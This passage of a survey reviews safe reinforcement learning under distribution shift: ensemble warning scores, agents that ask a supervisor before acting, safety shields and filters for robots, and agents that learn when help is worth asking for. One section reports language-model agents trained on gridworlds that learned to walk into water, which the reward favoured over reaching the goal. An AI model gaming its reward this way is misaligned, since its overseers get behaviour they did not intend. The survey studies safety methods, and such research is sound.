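They then tested whether disagreement could at least predict the fall, so that the agent could call for help. Each of the five agents estimates the return it expects from the current state. The warning score combines the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the five estimates:

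U = αμ + βσ

The weights α and β determine how much each part counts. With α = −1 and β = 1, a lower expected return or more disagreement among the agents raises the score. If all five agents estimate a return of 1, the score is −1. If they estimate 5, 4, 1, −2 and −3, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is about 3.2 and the score rises to about 2.2.

When agents trained on 10 levels were tested on 1,000 new ones, including the standard deviation improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less for predictions 10 steps ahead and for agents trained on more levels. Catastrophes were much easier to predict one step ahead than ten, so the warning was most accurate when the agent was probably already in the air and a supervisor could do nothing. Kenton and colleagues measured only the predictions and did not have a supervisor take over.

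### Asking before the first step into the water

In *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019), the agent asks a supervisor, called the parent, before it acts in unfamiliar surroundings. It judges familiarity by the four cells it could move to next, not by the whole map. A grid with four kinds of cell has at most 4⁴ = 256 such neighbourhoods, however large the map is.

The familiarity f of a neighbourhood is the number of times the agent has asked the parent for guidance there. The agent pauses to ask with probability pᶠ, where p is a setting between 0 and 1. In a neighbourhood where it has never asked, f is 0, so the agent always pauses. At p = 0.5, the probability falls to 50% after one question and 25% after two. At p = 0.99, it is still about 95% after five.

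When the agent pauses, it draws two different actions from its policy and asks which one the parent prefers. The parent can also answer "either". If both actions are too dangerous, the parent can answer "neither", and the agent draws again. The agent takes the approved action, stores the answer and trains its policy to predict the parent's preferences. In more familiar places, it sometimes records its behaviour and later asks the parent to compare two recordings.

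The agent measures familiarity by the questions it has asked, not by its visits, so it doesn't treat a place as safe just because it has been there often. On the cliff grid, it would ask the first time it stood at the edge.

Frye and Feige trained agents from scratch on the island until the agents learned the best policy. They repeated this 1,000 times for each method, and the table gives the averages.

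| Method | Deaths in training | Questions before acting | Questions about recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
| Learning from recordings only | 47 | none | 51 |
| Parenting, p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The agents in the second and fourth rows both asked about 50 questions, but one died 47 times and the other less than once. The cautious agent asked before it acted, while the other asked about actions it had already taken. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the timing of the questions rather than their number. The more cautious setting of p also seems worthwhile, since it required 18 more questions in total than p = 0.5 and prevented about 14 deaths, or about 0.8 deaths per extra question.

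In a task with a movable box, Frye and Feige first trained agents with a parent on 0, 20 or 40 maps, then counted the questions they needed on ten new but similar maps. Agents that had trained on more maps needed fewer questions.

Another test changed the map slightly after training by removing the coloured bars at its sides, which had shown the agent that a supervisor was present. In 100 trials without the bars, the agent never took the shortcut that the supervisor would have punished. In four of them, the change made it run into a wall, a harmless failure.

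Frye and Feige did not test Parenting on the lava world. After the bridge moves, a Parenting agent would already have asked about many of the neighbourhoods it meets, so it would probably ask far less often than an agent that compares whole maps. But part of its policy uses the whole map, and that part could still steer it wrongly in a neighbourhood that counts as familiar, where it might not ask.

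### Stopping safely without getting stuck

When no supervisor is available, the agent needs a fallback policy, and the simplest one on a grid is to stand still. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on grids adapted from Leike and colleagues' benchmark. The agent learned a route on one map, and the test map had a row of new obstacles across that route.

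Without protection, the agent kept to its old route and hit an obstacle. A basic shield, which replaced every unsafe move with a stop, prevented the collision. But the agent kept choosing the same unsafe move, so it stayed in front of the obstacle indefinitely.

Jin and colleagues added a short search to the shield. If the agent's planned moves are unsafe, the shield simulates the nearby states and recalculates the Q-values as if it will block unsafe moves there too. The agent still went round in a loop when the search covered only the next move. Searching one step further let it get around the obstacles, with about 6% more steps than the shortest safe route. Searching two steps further reduced the excess to about 5%, but raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

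Stopping worked better when the problem was temporary. On a second map, a gate on the agent's route stayed closed until the third time step. The agent with the basic shield waited at the gate and then took the shortest route. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, going around would have been quicker.

The shield already has a verified model of which moves are safe on the new map, so it doesn't have to detect that anything is unfamiliar. The experiment therefore tests only how the system responds. Even when all the dangerous moves are known, a fallback policy that ignores the goal can keep the agent safe but prevent it from completing its task.

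### Language models on the same grids

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the 2017 benchmark into text. At each step, the model receives the grid as rows of characters and chooses a direction. The prompt doesn't explain the goal, the rewards or the dangers.

They first tested four models from 2025 without any training on the grids. On the island, all four averaged between 43.7 and 46.0, close to the best possible score. On the lava world, where the best possible score is about 40, they averaged between −54.7 and −6.5. These models are well behind the best current ones, so the results are mainly useful for the kinds of mistake they reveal. In one episode, GPT-5-mini wrote that it was directly below the gap beside the lava. It had miscounted the columns and was still below a lava cell, so its next move was fatal. The model had identified the danger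 correctly but expressed no doubt, so a flag that relied on it to express uncertainty would not have fired.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the grids. The training method samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. These models averaged between −52 and −60 on the lava world before training, and all four sizes succeeded on it afterward, including in validation.

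The results were reversed on the island, where the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter models learned to walk into the water. They apparently mistook it for the goal, since both end the episode. The reward reinforced the mistake, because a model that enters the water on its third move loses only 3 points, while one that wanders for 50 steps loses 50. The 14 billion parameter model learned to reach the goal in one training run, but not reliably across runs. Assigning credit to individual steps did not solve the problem in the smaller models.

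An uncertainty flag would probably do little here, because training makes the model head for the water more consistently. The original island has a better signal: the agent's distance from the water. The agent can enter the water only from a square where this distance is 1, so asking for help on every such square would catch every fatal step without measuring uncertainty. On a small island, though, it would ask often.

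### Other kinds of change

A moved bridge is only one kind of distribution shift. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) distinguish five parts of the interaction that can change. They count a layout that stays fixed during an episode as part of the initial state, so moving the bridge between episodes is an initial-state shift. Wind or ice that alters the effect of a move shifts the transition dynamics.

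Wibowo and colleagues tested each kind of change on a 30 by 30 grid with ten obstacles. Three standard agents trained for 250 episodes, then for another 150 after one part of the environment changed. The adaptation score runs from 0 to 1 and combines performance around the change, performance at the end and the speed of recovery.

| What changed | How it changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
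| Initial state | Agent starts on the right, not at the bottom | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Transition dynamics | Obstacles move one cell per step | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Reward | Goal and collisions count for less, steps for more | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Observation | Agent's view shifts by one cell | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Policy implementation | Agent's action scores are rounded | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

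No agent adapted best to every change. The deep Q-network (DQN) adapted best to moving obstacles, which were the hardest change for the other two agents. Some differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Still, success on the lava world is weak evidence that an agent can cope with a faulty camera or a slippery floor.

The score measures how well an agent recovers, not whether it detects the change. When the time of a change is unknown, Wibowo and colleagues estimate it from a drop in average performance, though they add that such a drop does not prove a shift occurred or identify its cause. This method can work for an agent that can fail and keep learning, but in the lava world performance drops only after the agent has fallen in.

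Some changes are also invisible to a detector that checks only observations. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera image is mirrored. The agent still sees "left" in 70% of starts, so the detector finds nothing unusual. Once the agent moves, the image shifts in the wrong direction, which can reveal the fault. As with the changed wind on the cliff grid, only a flag that checks the results of the agent's moves would catch this.

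### How far to trust a gridworld

The main advantage of a gridworld is that the researcher knows the right action in every state. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a small task whose best policy is known, so the researchers can measure exactly how often the agent accepts unsafe advice. With a real robot, they would have to judge many of these cases by hand, and some mistakes would do no visible harm.

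Trials are also easy to repeat. Frye and Feige's 1,000 trials of ordinary reinforcement learning involved about 2.3 million simulated deaths. With that many trials, researchers can confidently distinguish 15 deaths from 47, or measure an average as low as 0.6.

Leike and colleagues describe their grids as minimal safety checks. An agent that fails on them is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated environment, but passing doesn't show that an agent would be safe there. One reason is that the grids have few states, and Parenting's familiarity rule works because the same few neighbourhoods keep recurring. A household robot rarely sees exactly the same surroundings twice, so it would need a learned measure of similarity, which could be wrong. Frye and Feige suggest a neural network for this but did not test one.

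The designer also chooses the hazards. Kenton and colleagues let their agents touch lava in training, then test them on lava in new positions. A good result shows that the agent can recognise a known danger in a new place, but gives no evidence about a new kind of danger, such as a pool of acid in a colour the agent has never seen. The blocker would have no labelled examples of acid.

The parent is the least realistic part of the Parenting experiments, because it is a program that calculates exactly which action is better, answers every question and never gets tired. Frye and Feige acknowledge that future tests should relax the assumption of perfect feedback. Even rare mistakes would matter. If 2% of the answers to the cautious agent's 49 questions sent it into the water, its average number of deaths would rise from 0.6 to about 1.6. The agent also trains on every answer, so it could later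 repeat a wrong action without asking.

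## Avoiding unfamiliar states: a cart-pole planner and robot safety filters

The Parenting agent stayed safe on the island because a supervisor answered its questions before it moved. Often no supervisor is available, or a robot moves too fast for one to step in. In those cases, an agent can use its uncertainty to stay in states that its training covered. But it will also avoid unfamiliar states that are safe.

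### Planning with a penalty for disagreement

Cart-pole is a standard control task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. Radic Webster and Flach (2021) used it in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* to test a planner that avoids states its models cannot predict well.

The planner relies on dynamics models, which are networks that predict the next state from the current state and an action. Radic Webster and Flach trained an ensemble of four. At every time step, the planner does the following:

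1. It draws 200 random sequences of ten actions.
2. It simulates each sequence 12 times. Each simulation uses one of the four models for all ten steps.
3. It scores the sequences and keeps the best 30%.
4. It draws new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process, for five rounds in total.
5. The agent takes the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again from the next state.

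The score of a sequence is its predicted reward minus a penalty for uncertainty:

score = total predicted reward − β × ω

Here ω measures how much the simulations differ in where the actions lead. For each step and each part of the state, such as the pole's angle, the planner calculates the variance of the predictions across the 12 simulations. It divides this by the usual variance for predictions that far ahead, because predictions spread out over time even in familiar states. ω is the average of these ratios. The designer chooses β, which sets how much reward the agent will give up for a more predictable plan. At β = 0, uncertainty doesn't affect the choice of plan.

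A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how β changes the choice. Suppose the planner uses only the pole's final angle, runs each of the four models once, and the usual variance is 1. Plan A earns a reward of 10, and the models predict final angles of −5°, −7°, −9° and −11°. Their variance is 5, so ω is 5. Plan B earns only 8, but the models predict 1°, 1°, 3° and 3°, so ω is 1.

| β | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Choice |
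|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | A |
| 0.25 | 8.75 | 7.75 | A |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | Tie |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | B |

The choice flips at β = 0.5, which is the difference in reward (2) divided by the difference in ω (4). If the designer multiplied every reward by ten, the choice would flip at β = 5, so a value of β that works for one task may be far too low or too high for another.

Unlike a flag, this penalty has no threshold, so the agent can still choose a plan through unfamiliar states if the plan's predicted reward is high enough. If every plan leads into unfamiliar states, the agent takes the one with the best score instead of stopping or asking for help.

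### What the cart-pole test measured

Radic Webster and Flach collected training data by moving the cart at random, then deleted every step where the pole's angle was below −6°. They trained the models on the remaining data and did not update them afterwards. As intended, the models disagreed more in the deleted region. When the planner started at the edge of that region, its action sequences shifted towards the familiar side.

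With the penalty, the agent spent fewer time steps in the deleted region but earned less reward, and β controlled the trade-off. Its results also varied less across three runs with different random seeds.

This is good evidence that the penalty keeps an agent near its training data, but weak evidence that it prevents accidents. The cart-pole is symmetrical, so a pole leaning 7° one way is no more dangerous than one leaning 7° the other way. The states that the agent gave up reward to avoid were unfamiliar only because the experimenters had deleted the data on them. Radic Webster and Flach also acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In a more random environment, the planner might avoid familiar states because their outcomes are unpredictable.

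As on the cliff grid, an agent that avoids unfamiliar states from the start cannot learn about them. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, addressed this by changing the penalty for uncertainty during training. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting pedestrians. Five networks predicted the probability of a collision for each of 11 short manoeuvres, and the penalty for each manoeuvre included the variance of these predictions. The weight on this variance rose from −50,000 to 200, so uncertainty counted in favour of a manoeuvre early in training and against it later. In situations it had not met in training, the robot had fewer collisions than one that ignored uncertainty.

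Lütjens and colleagues also penalized something narrower than unfamiliarity, since their measure rises only if the networks disagree about a collision. The cart-pole planner penalizes any disagreement about the next state, even if every predicted state is harmless.

### Switching to a trusted policy

An agent that cannot simulate its future can still switch to a fallback policy when its uncertainty is high. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) reports an early test of this approach on Pensieve, an agent that chooses the picture quality for each few seconds of streamed video. The fallback was a simple, widely tested rule.

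Rotman and colleagues trained Pensieve on one of six sets of network conditions and tested it on another, for 30 combinations in all. Pensieve usually did worse than the fallback, and sometimes worse than choosing the video quality at random. They compared three signals for switching to the fallback: a detector of unusual network conditions, disagreement among five agents, and disagreement among five estimates of the expected return. All three improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results.

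Disagreement among agents worked worst, and its average result was still worse than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five agents had learned different but equally good policies. The agents would then disagree even in familiar conditions, forcing the designer to set a lenient threshold. The detector gave the best average and worst-case results. When the training and test conditions matched, all three versions did better than the fallback but worse than Pensieve alone, because they sometimes switched to the fallback needlessly.

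A late switch means a few seconds of poor picture on a video player, but on a robot it may come after the damage is done. Lütjens and colleagues add that sudden switches to a safety controller can make a vehicle's driving uncomfortable and unpredictable, so they prefer a vehicle that keeps its distance from the start.

### Overriding a robot before it reaches an unfamiliar state

A safety filter can act earlier because it checks each action before the robot carries it out. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents one called UNISafe for robots that work from camera images. It uses a world model, a network that compresses the images into a list of numbers called the latent state and predicts how each action will change that state.

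The filter gives each latent state a safety value, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure from that state even if it acts as safely as it can. If an action is predicted to lead to a state whose value is too low, a fallback policy chooses the safest action instead.

Such a filter can fail when its world model is wrong. In an example from Seo and colleagues, a simulated car drives into an area that the training data did not cover and where it would fail. The world model wrongly predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so a filter that relied on this prediction would let the car continue.

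UNISafe therefore adds an ensemble that predicts the next latent state. Each member predicts a range of outcomes, and the uncertainty score is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. If all members predict the same wide range, the score is zero, because the spread comes from chance. If each predicts a narrow range in a different place, the combined range is wide and the score is high.

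Seo and colleagues set the threshold by measuring this score on familiar runs held out of training and choosing a level that such runs rarely exceed. Like any threshold set without examples of danger, it limits false alarms but not missed dangers.

The filter treats any predicted state above the threshold as a failure when it calculates safety values. Because these values account for future states, the robot can turn back while it is still in familiar states.

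The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. In a test where the car's training data included no states from the unsafe area, the filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it classified correctly to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 increased that share to 96%, but reduced the share for safe states to 85%.

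Seo and colleagues then simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
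| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the filter for known failures, but it overrode about five times as many actions. The last filter used the ensemble's variance without separating out chance. It prevented slightly more failures than UNISafe but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished, so separating out chance mainly helped the robot complete its task.

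Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower. They replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter that covered only known failures.

### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

*When World Models Lie* tested UNISafe on a car that crossed a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's uncertainty barely changed when the car entered the patch and stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. All the ensemble's members had learned from data at the normal speed, so they made similar wrong predictions.

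The paper's alternative filter compares each predicted latent state with the one it infers from the next camera image. It considers a wider range of states around its next prediction as recent errors grow, and evaluates the proposed action by the worst state in that range. When the car entered the slippery patch, the prediction error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

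In a hardware test, a robot arm had to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The researchers replayed failed throws and counted how many each filter rescued. When the camera images were out of date, the new filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the others. But UNISafe also rescued many throws when the tomato was suddenly jerked out of the dustpan, because its ensemble flagged the movement as unfamiliar.

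A filter based on observed errors can react only after a prediction has failed. The car still had room to turn at that point, but an agent that slips at a cliff edge would have no room to recover. An ensemble can give a warning before the failure, but only if its members disagree.

### Comparing risk and uncertainty as triggers

UNISafe responds to both known failures and unfamiliar states. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) measured how much each trigger contributes when a robot is still learning its task. Before each action, a network called a safety critic estimates the risk of a future safety violation and the epistemic uncertainty of that estimate.

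The critic produces both the risk estimate and its uncertainty in a single network pass. Alongside the risk estimate, it outputs three numbers, v, a and b, which give the uncertainty as b / (v(a − 1)). The number v represents the amount of evidence behind the estimate. If a is 3 and b is 2, for example, the uncertainty is 1 when v is 1 and 0.1 when v is 10. Training penalizes the critic for assigning high evidence to a wrong estimate. On the real robot, the calculation took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 8.2 for an ensemble of five critics.

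Shithil and Liu checked that this number reflects missing data. They trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 recordings of a robot getting stuck in the same place, then tested them on new recordings from that place. The uncertainty fell as training data increased.

If either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold, a recovery policy takes over until the robot's proposed actions are acceptable again. The recovery policy learned from people who steered the robot away from near-failures. Shithil and Liu used 50 successful and 50 failed runs to set the thresholds before the robot started learning.

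They tested the system on two simulated tasks and on a real arm that had to plug in a USB connector. Each cell in the table gives the success rate after training, followed by the average number of unsafe events during training.

| Task | No recovery policy | Triggered by risk | Triggered by risk or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a block (simulated) | 67%, 270 | 77%, 234 | 81%, 154 |
| Fit a nut on a peg (simulated) | 52%, 450 | 63%, 360 | 67%, 310 |
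| Plug in a USB connector (real) | 71%, 56 | 66%, 32 | 83%, 15 |

Across the three tasks, using both triggers led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than using risk alone and 31.1% fewer than using uncertainty alone. These percentages imply about 626 unsafe events with risk alone and 695 with uncertainty alone. Uncertainty alone was the weaker trigger, but it flagged dangers that the risk estimate missed.

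Adding uncertainty also raised the success rate on all three tasks, possibly because a robot that has fewer accidents gets more useful practice in the same time.

The critic was less reliable when Shithil and Liu added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables around the USB socket, missing 43% of unsafe runs. The recovery policy may also work less well in new surroundings, since it learned from demonstrations near known kinds of failure.

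### The objection that the agent becomes too timid

The objection is that unfamiliar states are often harmless, so all these designs can make an agent too timid, especially in varied surroundings.

In *When World Models Lie*, for example, a simulated arm using UNISafe as its filter stalled while trying to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. UNISafe repeatedly flagged the arm's state as unfamiliar, and the fallback policy often moved the arm into other unfamiliar states from which it couldn't recover. The paper suggests that the task's varied movements and contacts made the ensemble disagree more often. It also points out that a toppled vase is irreversible, whereas the robot can retry an unfinished task. Some excess caution may therefore be acceptable, but not if the robot rarely finishes its work.

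Filters that predict danger directly, rather than measuring uncertainty, can also be needlessly cautious. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested three such filters on a simulated ball that had to reach a goal in a maze with a randomly placed block. They set each filter to miss about 2% of dangerous actions, then measured how many safe actions it refused.

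The first filter used the latent state of the robot's planner. It blocked 30% of safe actions, and the ball reached only 39% of the reachable goals. A second filter, whose world model had also trained on safety labels, did no better. The third used a separate network trained only on safety labels. It blocked 16% of safe actions, and the ball reached 72% of the goals, the same as with no filter. About 7% of runs with this filter ended in a collision, compared with 48% without a filter.

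The planner's latent state did not record where the block was. The first filter therefore could not distinguish two scenes that differed only in the block's position, and had to accept an action in both or refuse it in both. As a result, it refused many safe actions and still accepted 15% of the dangerous actions that involved the block. The third filter accepted 3% of those. Better information about the block reduced both kinds of error, which moving the first filter's threshold could not do.

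Mootz and colleagues measure this problem by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse all ten to stop the dangerous one. In the planner's latent state, 96–97% of safe actions shared a cell with a dangerous one, compared with 44–46% in the separate network's latent state.

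### Being cautious only where it matters

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Uncertain Safety Critic to address the problem of timidity. The critic improves on the method in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), which deliberately overestimates the probability of failure so that the agent explores more carefully.

Overestimating danger can make everything look dangerous. An agent learns to be safer by changing its actions to lower the cost its critic predicts, where cost is the total of its safety violations. If the critic predicts a high cost everywhere, no change looks much better than another, and the agent stops improving.

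Bethell and colleagues instead vary the amount of overestimation by state and action. They give each example a score u, which is higher when a small change to the example would affect the critic more. A high score suggests that the critic has little similar data. The weight on the extra caution is log(1 + u), and it doubles if the predicted cost is above average. With invented values, an example with u = 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.1, while one with u = 9 gets about 2.3, or 4.6 if its predicted cost is above average.

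After each update, the method also picks out the most uncertain examples and estimates their costs from similar examples that the critic predicts confidently. When Bethell and colleagues left out this step, costs were higher on all six tasks they tested.

The table compares the full method with the conservative critic and with an agent that has no safety critic. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

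| Task | No safety critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 6.57, 1.05 | 6.56, 1.03 | 6.55, 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 8.74, 5.36 | 8.65, 5.28 | 8.84, 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 6.20, 9.50 | 5.48, 5.57 | 6.38, 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 7.51, 10.30 | 6.45, 6.49 | 7.69, 6.32 |
| FetchReach | −4.36, 8.19 | −1.53, 3.91 | 3.92, 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.71, 21.82 | 4.13, 2.71 | 3.76, 0.20 |

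The new critic had a lower cost than the conservative critic on five of the six tasks and a higher reward on four. Many of these differences are small relative to the variation in the results. Bethell and colleagues highlight a reduction of almost 40% in safety violations, which is for CarButton1 and relative to the agent with no safety critic. The conservative critic had an even lower cost on that task but earned less reward.

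The Uncertain Safety Critic's clearest gain is in the slope of its predicted cost, which shows the agent which direction is safer. On CarGoal2, the error in this slope was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic and 0.10 for the Uncertain Safety Critic, 83% lower than the ordinary one.

These results answer part of the objection, since an agent can use uncertainty to be more careful in some states than in others. But whether the weight is doubled depends on the critic's own cost estimate, which may be wrong in an unfamiliar state. If the critic underestimates a new danger, the state's uncertainty still adds some caution, but not the doubled amount. The method also shapes what the agent learns and doesn't flag states after training, so a robot that later meets a new kind of hazard would still need a filter or a person to call.

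## Learning when help is worth its price

The robots in the previous section were cautious because their designers had chosen a penalty, a threshold or a fallback policy. An agent can also learn from its rewards which action is cautious. If asking for help is an action with its own reward, the agent can compare asking with its other actions. But it can learn to ask when it is unsure without learning whether the answer will improve the outcome.

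### An action that always pays a little

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. For each image, the agent chooses one of eleven actions. Ten are the labels 0 to 9, which earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The eleventh represents asking for help and always earns 0.25, but the agent receives no information about it beyond its number and reward. Each image is a complete task, so the return is a single reward.

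After training, the agent receives images of clothing or letters. When an ordinary learner sees a picture of a boot, its predictions for the ten labels are guesses based on digits, and it doesn't ask for help if any of them exceeds 0.25. A single network trained this way asked for help on less than 2% of clothing images.

As in Chow's rule, the reward for asking sets a threshold, so asking is the better choice only when the most likely label has less than a 25% chance of being right. Mohammedalamen and colleagues define no correct action for the new images and judge the agent by how cautiously it behaves.

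### Planning for the worst reward models

To make the agent cautious, Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained an ensemble of 2,000 networks to predict rewards. The networks start from different random values and receive the digits in different orders. Their predictions are similar for familiar digits but often differ on the labels for a boot.

The networks all predict nearly the same reward for the help action. In an earlier version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2021) explain that training usually favours small weights. Because the help reward is the same for every image, each network can predict it with a constant, and the weights that link its prediction to the image shrink towards zero. The prediction therefore stays near 0.25 even for an image that looks nothing like a digit.

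The agent then computes its policy with a procedure called k-of-N:

1. It draws N reward models from the ensemble.
2. It calculates how much its current policy would earn under each one.
3. It averages the k models under which the policy would earn least.
4. It gives more probability to the actions that do better than the current policy under that average.
5. It repeats these steps with newly drawn models, 100 times in all.

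Suppose N is 4, and the four models predict rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0 for labelling a boot as a 7. All four predict 0 for every other label and 0.25 for asking for help.

| k | Label 7, averaged over the k worst models | Help | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Label 7 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.25 | Ask |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Ask |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | Ask |

When k equals N, the agent plans for the average model and behaves much like an ordinary learner. A smaller k makes it more cautious. The agent asks for help because the models make similar predictions about the reward for asking but about little else. The designer doesn't have to tell the agent that asking is safe or that boots are unfamiliar, and there is no separate flag.

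### How often the agent asked

The most cautious setting was 1-of-20. The table shows how often the agent chose the help action at this setting when it computed a separate policy for each image, and when it computed one policy for all the images.

| Images | Each image alone | All images together |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 89% | 29% |
| Letters | 68% | 6% |
| Familiar digits | About 2% | Almost never |

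When the agent treated each image alone, it asked for help 46 times as often as the ordinary learners on clothing and 69 times as often on letters. It asked less when it treated all the images together, because the procedure then picks the models that are worst on average. A model that predicts low rewards for one boot may predict high rewards for a shirt, so the disagreements partly cancel out.

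Most of the letters for which the agent did not request help look like digits, such as o, s, i, l and z. The networks all classified an o as a zero, so there was no disagreement to trigger a request.

The most cautious agent's accuracy on familiar digits was 96.9%, compared with 99.4% for the least cautious. Its average reward was only about 0.02 per image lower, because it received a reward of 0.25 for some of the images it did not label.

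The size of the reward for asking for help also affects how often agents ask. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues raised this reward to 0.5, the cautious agents asked for help on almost all the new images, but the most cautious one also asked on up to 7.6% of familiar digits. At 0.1, they asked less often on new images and almost never on familiar ones. An agent can therefore ask more often because of a higher reward, even if it is no more uncertain.

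The agent also needs enough experience to learn that asking for help brings a reliable reward. In another test, Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits. Networks with cautious settings asked for help on new images no more often than networks with other settings, because they had not learned that the help reward was constant. With 10% of the digits, the cautious networks did ask more often. An agent at the very start of training, when it has learned the least, may therefore not ask for help at all.

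### Caution when there is nobody to ask

In a second task, the agent has no help action, and higher labels bring larger rewards and penalties. Choosing label a earns a + 1 if it is right and loses (a + 2)/9 if it is wrong. Label 0 earns 1 or loses about 0.2, while label 9 earns 10 or loses about 1.2. A random guess loses 0.1 on average whichever label the agent picks. On images of clothing, the cautious agents chose lower labels than the other agents. A detector of unfamiliar images could not have produced this behaviour by itself, because the designer specified no safe action for it to trigger.

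A third task adds a help action that earns 0.05 when a signal shows that help is available and loses about 1.2 when it is not. The cautious agents often asked for help with clothing images when help was available. When it was not, they never asked and chose low labels instead. But caution reduced performance more in this task than in the earlier ones. With help available and each image treated alone, the most cautious agent labelled only 84% of familiar digits correctly, asked for help on about 10%, and mislabelled the rest. The least cautious agent labelled 99% correctly.

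Mohammedalamen and colleagues also tested a multi-step task, a gridworld in which a car drives along a two-lane road with a ditch on each side. The agent earns 1 for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each ditch space and loses twice its speed when it hits an obstacle. Its speed ranges from 0 to 3, but it can see only two spaces ahead. Obstacles appear only in the ditches during training, but also appear on the road during the test.

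The cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds. The least cautious ones almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. None of the agents had learned the penalty for a collision on the road. Some reward models extended the penalty from the ditch to the road and others did not, so a policy that planned for the worst-case models took it into account. After counting the points earned for distance, a collision at speed 3 loses 3 points, while one at speed 1 loses only 1. Slowing down therefore reduces the loss even when the car cannot avoid the obstacle.

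### Uncertainty about rewards only

The method covers uncertainty about rewards but not about where actions lead, because Mohammedalamen and colleagues assume that the agent knows the effects of its actions even in new states. Their opening example is a car that encounters snow for the first time. Snow changes how the road looks and makes it more hazardous. The method could make the car cautious about the unfamiliar appearance, but it cannot represent uncertainty about the braking distance. The researchers expect that a sound method for uncertainty about the effects of actions would need policies that depend on the whole history of states, which are much harder to compute.

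Their implementation also stores the policy in a table and has to evaluate it exactly, which limits it to small problems. Because the help action always gives the same reward, the agent learns nothing about how good the help is, and would ask just as often if the supervisor knew nothing useful.

In a follow-up, *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) simulated a plant-watering robot that sees its reward only if it accepts a penalty of 0.2 to be monitored for that step. An agent that learned to predict rewards from the ones it had seen soon stopped requesting monitoring, while an agent that treated unseen rewards as zero kept requesting it at every step. The first agent could stop because each reward it saw taught it something that reduced its need to see the next one.

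### Asking when the outcome varies

HULA, an earlier method for robots, uses the variance of the return as its signal. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, reason that an agent should ask when its outcome could be very good or very bad. Alongside the Q-value of each action, written Q, the agent learns M, the expected square of the return. The variance is then

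Var(R) = M − Q²

If an action leads to a return of 10 or 0 with equal probability, Q is 5, M is 50 and the variance is 25. When the variance in a state reaches a threshold, the supervisor chooses the action.

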